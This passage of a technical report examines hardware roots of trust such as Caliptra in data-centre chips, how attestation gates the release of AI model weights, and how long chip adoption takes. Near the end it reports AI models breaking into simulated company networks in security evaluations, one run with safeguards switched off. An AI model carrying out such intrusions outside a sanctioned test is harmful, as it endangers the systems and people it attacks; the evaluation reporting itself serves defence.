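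Some of this description was probably a plan, although it is written in the present tense. Caliptra 1.0 was about half a year old, which is too little time to manufacture a chip with the finished design and install it in servers. Google also buys its GPUs from other companies, and Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre GPU at the time, came out before the Caliptra design was complete. The same document lists OpenTitan as used in Google's Titan chips, yet Google's engineers were still getting OpenTitan working in data centres in March 2026. Google therefore implied that TPUs in general have or will have Caliptra, but did not confirm it for any particular generation.

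Axion, Google's Arm-based server CPU, belongs to one of the classes that Google Cloud mentions, but the passage on Caliptra doesn't name Axion or describe its root of trust.

More is public about Ironwood, a TPU that Google was deploying at scale in August 2025. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025) describes an "integrated root-of-trust" controller with hardware support for secure boot and for secure testing and debugging. The chip also supports two PCIe standards that let the host computer request a device's identity and measurements. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy describe confidential computing as a key requirement of internal and cloud customers for training and serving language models. They don't mention Caliptra by name.

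The controller could be Google's own design, or it could include Caliptra. It almost certainly doesn't contain the finished Caliptra Subsystem, because the project released the RTL for that only four months before Google described Ironwood's deployment. Any Caliptra block in Ironwood is therefore probably version 1.x, which leaves secure boot and debug control largely to the rest of the chip, so Google would still have needed its own circuits for those functions.

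### Microsoft's Maia 200, Cobalt 200 and a different security chip

Microsoft's servers contain a security chip, the Azure Integrated HSM, that is easy to confuse with Caliptra. A hardware security module (HSM) stores cryptographic keys and uses them on behalf of software, so the software never holds the keys. In his 2025 slides, Kelly described the Azure Integrated HSM as "Deployed in all new Azure servers in 2025". He listed Caliptra as a separate part of Azure's architecture and did not say that it was in all new servers. Elsewhere, Microsoft has also described the HSM as a chip within its servers and Caliptra as part of its work with the open-source community.

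Cloud companies traditionally keep HSMs in central clusters, which servers reach over the network. According to Microsoft, these clusters can become bottlenecks as workloads grow, and a failure or breach in one can affect many customers. The Integrated HSM puts the same protection inside each server. It protects keys, whereas Caliptra is meant to prove what the surrounding chip is running, and a server could have either one without the other.

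Cobalt 200 is Microsoft's second Arm-based server CPU, and its first production servers were running by November 2025. Bilgin and Stemen (2025) report in *Announcing Cobalt 200* that it encrypts memory by default, through a memory controller that Microsoft designed. It also supports Arm's system for isolating a virtual machine from the cloud company's own software. Cobalt 200 servers contain the Integrated HSM. Bilgin and Stemen mention neither Caliptra nor any other root of trust in the CPU. A modern server CPU almost certainly has a root of trust, so the omission is weak evidence that Cobalt 200 lacks Caliptra.

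Microsoft's overview of its custom chips gives the purpose of Maia 200, its accelerator for running AI models, but doesn't describe the chip's security. No public statement appears to link Maia 200 to Caliptra, so it is unclear whether the chip contains the Caliptra block.

### AMD's MI455X and "Venice"

AMD launched its Instinct MI400 accelerators and "Venice" server CPUs in July 2026. According to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), Anthropic plans to deploy up to two gigawatts of MI455X accelerators, and OpenAI expected to start using racks of them in the fourth quarter. Security flaws in these chips could therefore expose the weights of some of the world's most capable models.

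In its technical white paper, AMD describes a "silicon root of trust" on the MI455X that blocks untrusted firmware and supports attestation over SPDM, but does not name Caliptra. The accelerator can extend a confidential virtual machine's protection from the CPU to the GPU, and can encrypt traffic between the 72 GPUs in a Helios rack, AMD's design for large AI systems. That encryption is optional, so before sending its model to a rack, a company would want evidence that the operator has switched it on.

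AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* also promises "encrypted memory" and continuous attestation for the rack. It is unclear whether the encrypted memory includes the memory inside the GPU package, because the white paper describes encryption only on the links. AMD may mean the memory attached to the CPUs, which its server processors have been able to encrypt for years.

StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) describes Venice's root of trust as enhanced, with 4,096-bit RSA and post-quantum algorithms. AMD also added a feature that lets a chip attest to its manufacturing history, and defences against physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes. StorageReview lists certification at Level 1 of FIPS 140-3, the lowest of the standard's four levels. Microsoft designed its Integrated HSM for Level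 3, which requires strong resistance to tampering. AMD's announcement (AMD, 2026) mentions only "a hardened security foundation".

Kelly's list of Caliptra's circuits includes engines for elliptic curves and post-quantum algorithms but none for RSA, so the RSA support means that AMD's established security processor probably still controls the boot. Caliptra could also be present, since in passive mode it runs alongside a chip's own root of trust. The "integration" that CHIPS Alliance credited to AMD in 2024 could plausibly be in Venice, but no public source appears to connect the two.

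### Nvidia's GPUs

The best technical account of an Nvidia root of trust comes from outside researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, who studied the H100, Nvidia's first generation of GPU with confidential computing. They published their findings in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) and then in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues).

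The H100 divides its security work among several small RISC-V processors that Nvidia designed. The Foundation Security Processor starts early in the boot and checks the signatures on the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. The GPU System Processor also negotiates encryption keys with the driver on the CPU. A third processor, SEC2, has sole access to an identity key that Nvidia burns into each chip's fuses.

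Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor in Nvidia's GPU produces the attestation report. According to Nvidia's patents it is SEC2, but according to an Nvidia talk it is the Foundation Security Processor. The firmware is closed, so the researchers modified Nvidia's open-source driver, intercepted messages between the software and the GPU, and compared the results with the patents. They think the difference doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. Still, the eight specialists needed considerable work to infer design details of a kind that Caliptra's public documentation provides.

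Less detail is available for Nvidia's newer chips. In 2025, Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to add Trusted I/O, which lets a GPU exchange data directly with a virtual machine's protected memory. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of Nvidia, announced a talk on the next platform, Vera Rubin, about attesting a whole rack of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. Neither their summary nor Nvidia's overview of its attestation services mentions Caliptra. Both cover how evidence is checked rather than the circuits that produce it, so they might not mention Caliptra even if the chips contained it.

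Nvidia votes on Caliptra's technical committee, and its security team found the most severe Caliptra flaw of 2026. It could be doing this work for a future chip, or for Caliptra blocks in components it buys, such as BMCs.

### The 2022 targets

| Founder | Chip | Root of trust described in public | Status of Caliptra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ironwood TPU | Integrated controller for secure boot and debugging | Implied for TPUs as a class; not named for Ironwood |
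| Google | Axion CPU | No details in the Titanium passage on Caliptra | Implied for CPUs as a class; Axion not named |
| Microsoft | Cobalt 200 CPU | None mentioned at launch; separate HSM in the server | Planned for Microsoft's chips; unmentioned for Cobalt 200 |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 accelerator | None mentioned in Microsoft's overview | Planned for Microsoft's chips; unmentioned for Maia 200 |
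| AMD | Instinct MI455X | Silicon root of trust with SPDM | Unmentioned |
| AMD | EPYC "Venice" | Enhanced root of trust with RSA and post-quantum algorithms | Planned for AMD's server products; unmentioned for Venice |
| Nvidia | Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Attestation services; the detailed outside study covers the older H100 | Unmentioned |

SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that Google and Microsoft aimed to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. It expected every chip from the four founders, which also include Nvidia, to contain the block. Almost two years after the end of 2024, these descriptions do not confirm Caliptra in any named processor from the four companies.

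The companies could still have met the target in a limited sense, because "in their own silicon" could have meant test chips with an early version of Caliptra. Google Cloud's September 2024 description would fit that reading. The target is therefore unverified rather than missed. But the prediction that Caliptra would soon be in every data-centre chip was far too optimistic, since even the founders don't treat it as a standard feature in their launch material.

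Customers may eventually be able to check for themselves whether an accelerator uses Caliptra. Caliptra produces a distinctive certificate chain, so anyone who obtains such a chain from an accelerator has good evidence that the block is present and in use. A chip that returns a different chain could still use Caliptra for internal checks.

### How an accelerator gets the key to a model

Suppose an AI company rents GPUs in someone else's data centre. It stores its model's weights there in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key in a key service that it controls. With a GPU like the H100, the key could reach the machine as follows:

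1. The CPU starts a confidential virtual machine, encrypts its memory and isolates it from the data centre's own software. The CPU then signs a report on the virtual machine.
2. Software in the virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU and sends it a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report containing its identity, its firmware measurements and its security settings.
3. A verifier traces both signatures to the manufacturers' certificates, checks that nobody has revoked those certificates and compares the measurements with reference values.
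4. If both reports satisfy the AI company's policy, the key service encrypts the decryption key so that only this virtual machine can read it.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a session key and puts them in a buffer that the GPU can read. The GPU copies them into its protected memory and decrypts them there.

Nvidia provides much of the third step. It runs a remote attestation service, publishes reference measurements and reports whether a certificate is still valid. It also offers software kits for building attestation into other systems. Cloud companies already sell such services. By 2025, Microsoft offered confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs to all customers and was previewing confidential use of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. AI companies can therefore use attestation to protect their model weights without waiting for Caliptra.

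Google uses a related method to protect its own machines. Each machine has a sealed credential that the operating system can use only if the boot measurements satisfy Google's policy, so a machine's use of the credential is evidence that it booted correctly. Google Cloud calls this implicit attestation. It works well when one company owns the machines and sets the policy. An AI company that wants protection from the machines' owner needs a policy the owner can't change, so the AI company should control the key service.

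Large models make the process harder because their weights are spread over many accelerators. The machine that Gu and colleagues tested had eight H100s, but its confidential mode supported only one at a time. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has dozens of GPUs, along with CPUs and switches, and the verifier needs evidence about all of them. An attacker who replaces one GPU with a device they control could receive part of the model.

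Nertney and Gilson identify relay and substitution attacks as problems the industry still has to solve. In a relay attack, a false device forwards the verifier's nonce to a genuine GPU elsewhere and returns that GPU's report. The signature is valid and the nonce is fresh, so checking them doesn't detect the fraud. The report must also be tied to the encrypted session that will carry the weights, so that only the GPU that signed the report can decrypt them. Nertney and Gilson also mention gaps in the standards for attestation policies and inconsistent implementations among companies, the problem Caliptra's founders wanted to solve.

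### What Caliptra would strengthen

A Caliptra block in the accelerator would mainly improve the second step. Its key vault should keep the identity key safe even if an attacker finds a bug in the firmware, and its cumulative register would show that the accelerator had previously run a vulnerable version of Caliptra's firmware. It would also make the third step easier, because the verifier could match the hash of Caliptra's firmware to public source code and use much of the same software for chips from different companies. The Hot Chips presentation gives this as one reason for consistency, because customers can see the measurements of confidential devices.

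The benefit is smaller for the firmware that handles the weights. In passive mode, an AI company would still have to trust the chipmaker's private boot code to measure that firmware correctly. Subsystem mode reduces this dependence, but the firmware can still be private, so its measurement proves only that the accelerator is running a version the chipmaker has approved.

#### Memory and physical attacks

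After the key release, the GPU's memory holds the decrypted weights. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 doesn't encrypt this memory while it is running. Instead, it relies on access controls, which can reserve about 90% of the memory as a protected region and force all transfers through encrypted channels. The GPU also has to erase the memory before another customer uses it, because any leftover data could be read.

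Nvidia's and Caliptra's threat models both exclude attacks that open the chip package and probe the connections inside. This is reasonable for most customers, because the memory is in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker can't simply put an interposer in a memory slot, and opening the package is likely to destroy the chip. But Caliptra wouldn't stop someone who managed to probe the memory connections from reading the weights. Memory encryption would help, and the memory controller would have to provide it.

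The CPU may be an easier target. Nvidia's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine, which holds the weights in decrypted form before they reach the GPU. An attack on the CPU's memory, such as TEE.fail, could therefore expose the weights or the keys that protect them, however good the GPU's root of trust is, and Caliptra in the CPU wouldn't prevent this.

#### The certificate authority and the key service

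A verifier accepts an accelerator's identity because the manufacturer's certificate authority has signed it. Anyone who controls that authority could certify a key that exists only in software, then use that key to sign whatever measurements the verifier expects. Caliptra can't prevent this, because the fake accelerator doesn't need to contain a Caliptra block.

A cloud company could issue an owner certificate for each accelerator's Caliptra identity when it installs the machine. If a verifier required both this certificate and the chip vendor's, an attacker would have to compromise both companies. If the verifier accepted the cloud company's certificate alone, the AI company would only be trusting a different authority, which in this example is the company it rents the machines from.

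A root of trust also cannot correct a bad policy. If the AI company forgets to remove an old firmware version from its approved list, the key service will release the key to an accelerator with known flaws. The same will happen if an attacker takes over the verifier. The company can reduce this risk by running its own verifier instead of relying on the chipmaker's service, but it will still need reference measurements from the chipmaker.

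### Proprietary and open roots of trust compared

A proprietary root of trust with good attestation already provides most of the protection in this example. Even without a public design, it can prove that an accelerator is genuine and its firmware is current, and set up an encrypted channel for the weights. These functions protect the AI company against a data-centre employee who installs altered firmware, or a hacker who has taken over the server's operating system.

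The AI company has to trust the chipmaker with or without Caliptra. The chipmaker designs the circuits that process the decrypted weights and signs the firmware that controls them. A chipmaker that wanted to steal the weights could hide a backdoor outside the root of trust. Publishing the root of trust is therefore much more useful against honest mistakes than against a malicious chipmaker.

Unintentional flaws are common enough to justify the effort. In a February 2026 bulletin, AMD (2026) disclosed flaws in its EPYC processors that its own staff and outside auditors had found. One, rated 8.7 out of 10, could let a privileged attacker switch on a debug interface inside the chip. The bulletin shows that closed designs also receive serious audits, but customers usually can't tell how much of the chip the auditors examined or have their own experts repeat the work.

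With an auditable design, customers could check how the root of trust makes its measurements and what it leaves out, and read the code behind a security fix instead of relying on a short description. Researchers like Gu and colleagues could spend their time looking for flaws instead of working out which processor does what.

Microsoft has published the firmware and an OCP S.A.F.E. audit report for its Integrated HSM chip, and it plans to release the driver and the rest of the software. An accelerator company could do the same for its existing root of trust, which would be much less work than replacing it with Caliptra. Outsiders could then check the firmware, but they couldn't inspect the circuits unless the company published those too.

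For an AI company choosing where to run its model now, the quality of the attestation matters more than whether the root of trust is open. If a cloud company doesn't share an accelerator's Caliptra reports, the AI company can't use them to decide when to release a key, and would be better off with a closed root of trust whose reports it can check directly. Among accelerators with good attestation, an open root of trust would be an advantage, especially if Caliptra also checks the accelerator's own firmware.

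## Why a finished design takes years to reach a data centre

CHIPS Alliance published the RTL for Caliptra 2.1 in October 2025. Before an AI company can rent an accelerator that contains it, a chipmaker has to choose the block, connect it to the rest of the chip, manufacture and correct the chip, and give every unit an identity. The chipmaker's customers then have to install the chip and set up software to check it. Chipmakers rarely publish the dates of these steps, so the best evidence comes from OpenTitan, ASPEED's AST2700 and industry surveys.

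### Choosing the block in time

Early in a project, a chipmaker decides which blocks the chip will contain, how they will connect and roughly how much space each will get. After this **architecture freeze**, large teams work in parallel, assuming these decisions won't change.

Caliptra is tiny compared with an accelerator but awkward to add late in a chip's design, because it connects to the reset circuits, fuses, debug ports and boot process. If the chipmaker already has its own security processor, giving Caliptra control of the boot also means rewriting firmware that other teams depend on.

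A company can start planning before the final release. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025) existed as a draft in January 2025, nine months before the 2.1 version. A chipmaker could therefore have reserved space and planned the connections using the draft, then replaced the early RTL with the final code. No company using Caliptra appears to have published how long it took to choose it.

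### What the integrator has to build

CHIPS Alliance doesn't expect integrators to change the Subsystem's internals. The only setting they may change in its main configuration file is the size of the second controller's ROM. Integrators work mostly on the parts that depend on the factory or on the rest of the chip.

The published RTL doesn't include the physical memories, so the integrator has to supply them for both processors, the mailboxes and the post-quantum accelerator, then connect them through ports at the Subsystem's edge. The integrator also replaces the sample bus with its own and swaps some generic circuits for versions from the factory's library. One of these circuits passes signals between parts of the chip that run on different clocks. Engineers have to check that its replacement behaves the same way, because a mistake could cause rare failures that are hard to reproduce.

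The fuses also come from outside the project. In Design & Reuse's *From Specification to Silicon*, eMemory warns that an attacker with an electron microscope can see which ordinary fuses a factory has blown. eMemory sells an alternative, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise this danger, but the Caliptra specification also calls for shielded fuses.

In subsystem mode, CHIPS Alliance no longer lets integrators replace Caliptra's random number generator with their own, so they have to supply a physical noise source for it. NIST has a separate standard for such sources, SP 800-90B. According to eMemory, sources that chipmakers develop themselves are often unstable, which makes certification difficult.

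Reset and debug connections need similar care. Shortly before some resets, the Subsystem sends a warning so that security signals can switch to safe values. Unlocking debugging on a production chip also requires a signal showing that someone is physically present, which the integrator must connect to a pin. If the integrator left this signal permanently on, the chip would lose that protection even if Caliptra's own code was correct.

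The integrator can reuse the Caliptra project's tests for the block itself but has to write new ones for these connections. Verification takes about half the time on a typical chip project, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which surveyed 604 engineers and managers but doesn't give that time in months. OpenTitan took 43 months from launch to tape-out, but its engineers wrote a whole chip from scratch, so a company adding a finished block should need much less time.

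### First silicon and respins

The OpenTitan project announced validated samples eight months after tape-out. Engineers use such samples to find faults that simulations missed. If firmware can't work around a fault, the company has to correct the design and manufacture the chip again (a respin). A small correction may change only the wiring layers, which is faster and cheaper than remaking the whole chip.

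Most projects need at least one respin. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of chip projects reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline up to 2024 was especially steep among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including large cloud companies. Google and Microsoft have more experience than most such companies, so the average may overstate their difficulties.

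A serious fault elsewhere on the chip, such as in an accelerator's memory controller, can force a respin that delays Caliptra even if Caliptra itself has no faults. Schedules also slip before tape-out. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that 75% of projects in the 2024 survey were late, compared with about two-thirds historically.

OpenTitan took 12 months to go from first working samples to production, and ASPEED expected the AST2700 to take about two years. The final step, from production to launch, can be much quicker for a chip that customers are already waiting for. AMD announced in May 2026 that it was ramping up production of its "Venice" processor, according to Electronics Media's *AMD EPYC Venice Processor Enters Production on TSMC 2nm Technology*. It launched the processor two months later.

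### Giving each chip an identity

A newly manufactured Caliptra chip has no unique device secret and no certificate. The Caliptra specification describes three ways to create the secret in subsystem mode. Caliptra can generate it, the factory can supply it, or the chip can combine random bits from both. If Caliptra generates the secret, the factory's computers don't need to handle it, so a thief has fewer places to copy it from.

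The factory's test equipment starts this process by setting a bit in one of Caliptra's registers. Caliptra's ROM confirms that the chip is still in its manufacturing state, reads random bits from its generator and sends them to the fuse controller. The equipment then burns those bits into the fuses.

The equipment then sets another bit to ask for Caliptra's certificate request, reads the request from the mailbox and sends it to the chipmaker's certificate authority. The authority keeps its signing key in a hardware security module (HSM) connected to the production line.

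Chipmakers can buy hardware security modules from companies such as Thales, whose brief *Strengthening the Fundamental Security Pillars for Caliptra* lists the other keys that need protection, including firmware-signing keys. Chipmakers still have to make the system fast enough for mass production and secure enough for a factory that another company may own. The specification also recommends that they run an online service to report revoked identity certificates.

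Verifiers need reference measurements as well as certificates, so the chipmaker has to publish new hashes whenever it updates the firmware. This can be awkward for large packages such as BMC firmware, which is usually a single signed image, because a change to one small component alters the measurement of the whole image. According to CHIPS Alliance, engineers from Microsoft and the security company KonaSense have proposed measuring each component separately and recording the results in a public log that nobody can rewrite.

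### Bringing the chips into a fleet

When the chips arrive, the operator still has to register each chip's identity, run a verifier and decide what happens when a check fails. A large operator would probably begin by recording failures without blocking any machines, because otherwise one missing reference measurement could take thousands of healthy servers out of service.

Many operators also want to issue their own certificates for their hardware. SPDM had no common method for finding a chip's keys, requesting a certificate and installing it, so operators needed a different integration for each supplier. Engineers from Google and AMD planned to present a solution in October 2026. It ties the certificate request to the chip's existing identity and measurements. For now it uses messages SPDM reserves for individual vendors, but the Open Compute Project hopes to make it part of SPDM 1.5.

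These tasks can take a long time even for an experienced company. Google expected to use OpenTitan in its data centres soon after the first Chromebooks, but was still getting the chip working there 13 months after it announced production.

### FIPS 140-3 and its shrinking queue

US federal agencies generally have to use cryptographic products certified under FIPS 140-3, so cloud companies want certificates for hardware that serves government customers. An approved laboratory tests the product and submits a report to NIST, whose reviewers check it and send back questions. The whole process takes 18 to 30 months and can cost over $200,000, according to ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*.

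Modules used to spend much of that time waiting for review. The Nitro Card Security Engine, part of Amazon's server hardware, was on NIST's list for at least 377 days, from May 2025 to June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It waited 329 days for the review to start, and the review and follow-up questions took another 48. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel networking module lists 250 days of waiting out of at least 341.

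The queue is now much shorter. Lawlor (2025) told a conference that NIST had 236 products in process in September 2025, with an estimated 15 people to handle them, and aimed to eliminate the queue by mid-2026. NIST's *Modules in Process List* (2026) had 182 products on 24 November 2026. Only 12 of the 174 products it names were waiting for a review to start, and eight of those had waited less than a month. The other four, all SK hynix drives, had waited between 11 and 15 months. A laboratory must pay a fee before the review begins, so NIST may not be responsible for those delays.

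A new product could therefore get a certificate faster than ABI Research estimates, but it would still need laboratory tests and a review. SafeLogic, which sells cryptographic software, submitted a post-quantum product on 19 May 2026 and expected a certificate by the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). SafeLogic was still answering NIST's questions six months later, and hardware may well take longer.

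No product on NIST's list has "Caliptra" in its name. The list includes security blocks for drives from Samsung and Kioxia, which helped develop L.O.C.K., but the product names don't show whether the blocks contain Caliptra.

Certification can also conflict with security updates. A certificate covers specific versions of the hardware and firmware, so a chipmaker that fixes a bug may need NIST to approve the change. Until then, some operators may have to choose between the certified firmware and the fixed version.

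### An estimated schedule for one accelerator

The following schedule is an estimate for a chipmaker that adopts the 2.1 RTL for a new accelerator as soon as the RTL comes out in October 2025. No company has published a similar schedule. The figures before tape-out are assumptions about how long a large, experienced team would take. The later figures are based on OpenTitan, the AST2700 and Venice, with some adjustments for the accelerator market.

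| Stage | Published comparison | Optimistic case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL release to architecture freeze | None | 2 months, to December 2025 | 6 months, to April 2026 |
| Freeze to tape-out | None for a similar chip | 12 months, to December 2026 | 18 months, to October 2027 |
| Tape-out to working samples | OpenTitan: 8 months | 4 months, to April 2027 | 8 months, to June 2028 |
| Samples to volume production, including respins | OpenTitan: 12 months; AST2700: about 24 | 8 months, to December 2027 | 18 months, to December 2029 |
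| Production to first use in a data centre | Venice: 2 months to launch; OpenTitan: 13 months to Chromebooks | 2 months, to February 2028 | 6 months, to June 2030 |
| Total | | 28 months | 56 months |

The optimistic case is faster after tape-out than OpenTitan was, because a late accelerator can cost its maker billions of dollars in sales. It allows time for one small respin but not a major one. The slow case includes at least one major respin but is still faster between samples and production than the AST2700 was. ASPEED could keep selling its previous BMC while it finished the new one, whereas an accelerator that took two years at this stage might be obsolete when it arrived.

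Certification could add a few months for some customers. If the chipmaker started the FIPS process with its first working samples and finished in 12 months, it would have a certificate in April 2028, two months after the first deployment. If the process took 30 months, ABI Research's upper figure, the slow chip would get its certificate in December 2030, six months after deployment. A respin could push back both dates, because the laboratory needs to test the final hardware.

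Adopting a release immediately is also risky. The first two versions of the 2.1 ROM contained the flaw CVE-2026-11835, which Caliptra disclosed in summer 2026. A company that had taped out that spring would have made the flaw permanent in its chips. In the optimistic case, tape-out comes in December, so the company has time to switch to the corrected ROM.

#### Missing the freeze by a month

If the chipmaker had frozen the accelerator's architecture in September 2025, it would have missed the Caliptra 2.1 release by one month. It might have planned for version 2.0, which already had secure boot and post-quantum attestation. Otherwise, it would have had to reopen the design, or ship the accelerator with its existing root of trust and wait until the next generation to add Caliptra.

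The delay from missing a freeze depends on how often the company starts a new design. If the next freeze came a year later, in September 2026, Caliptra would reach a data centre in November 2028 on the optimistic schedule, so missing the freeze by one month would have delayed it by nine months. If the company froze a new design only every two years, the date would be November 2029, a delay of 21 months. On the slow schedule, the two dates would be November 2030 and November 2031.

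The chip generation without Caliptra would also stay in service for years after its successor arrived, so an operator would have to support both kinds of attestation or accept that some of its accelerators couldn't provide the new kind.

### Which stages AI could shorten

AI should help most between the architecture freeze and tape-out. Siemens says engineers already use it to write tests, look for gaps in them and diagnose failures. Flaherty reports in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* that Siemens also sells a set of verification tools that use AI agents. Verification suits AI because a simulator or a proof checker can often show whether the result is right. The fall in first-silicon success since 2024 is weak evidence against such tools, because chips have become more complex and many of the surveyed projects began before today's models existed.

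If AI halved the time from freeze to tape-out, the optimistic date would move from February 2028 to August 2027, and the slow one from June 2030 to September 2029. Even if this stage took no time, the two schedules would still last 16 and 38 months.

Finding more bugs before tape-out might save as much time as designing the chip faster, because every respin requires manufacturing the chip again. MacDonald and colleagues' AI agents found flaws in Caliptra for tens of dollars per scan, so a chipmaker can afford to scan its own connecting circuits and boot code many times. AI could also speed up work on sample chips by helping engineers find the causes of faults.

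Other stages depend on physical processes or on decisions by other organisations. A factory has to build a chip layer by layer, and customers may want to run new hardware for weeks to catch faults that appear only under sustained use. NIST is developing a system to automate parts of FIPS validation and already has a demonstration server, according to atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*. That could save several months, but only if NIST and the laboratories agree to rely on it. Operators could use AI to write the software for their verifiers, but they would still have to decide when to trust that software with their fleets.

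### Protecting the hardware already in use

Attackers' tools are improving much faster than chips can. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network had stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. The accelerator in the optimistic schedule would have spent those eight months in design and only now be ready for tape-out.

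In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model's fastest run at attacking a company network took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 had switched off the model's safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test did not measure attacks on chips or firmware. But an attacker who gains administrator access to a server can often try to change its firmware next, so more successful break-ins would give attackers more chances to tamper with firmware.

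A root of trust wouldn't prevent the original break-in, so operators need ordinary defences first. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by urging organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). In a data centre, the BMCs are an obvious place to start. Operators can move them to a separate management network and limit who can connect to it.

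Operators can also make better use of the roots of trust they already have by verifying the measurements in their servers' TPMs and turning on rollback protection where the hardware has it. AI companies that rent GPUs like Nvidia's H100 can already release model keys only after attestation succeeds.

Some older chips will remain unsafe even with current firmware. Shen and Qin showed how to extract the attestation secret from AMD's Milan processors, so an operator can't rely on a Milan server's attestation report if an attacker may have controlled that machine. The operator can keep those servers for less sensitive work and put model weights on newer processors.

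Operators who set up verifiers, certificate records and procedures for failed checks now would also be preparing for Caliptra. They would still have to add its certificates and reference measurements, but they could cut some of the months between production and first use in the slow schedule.
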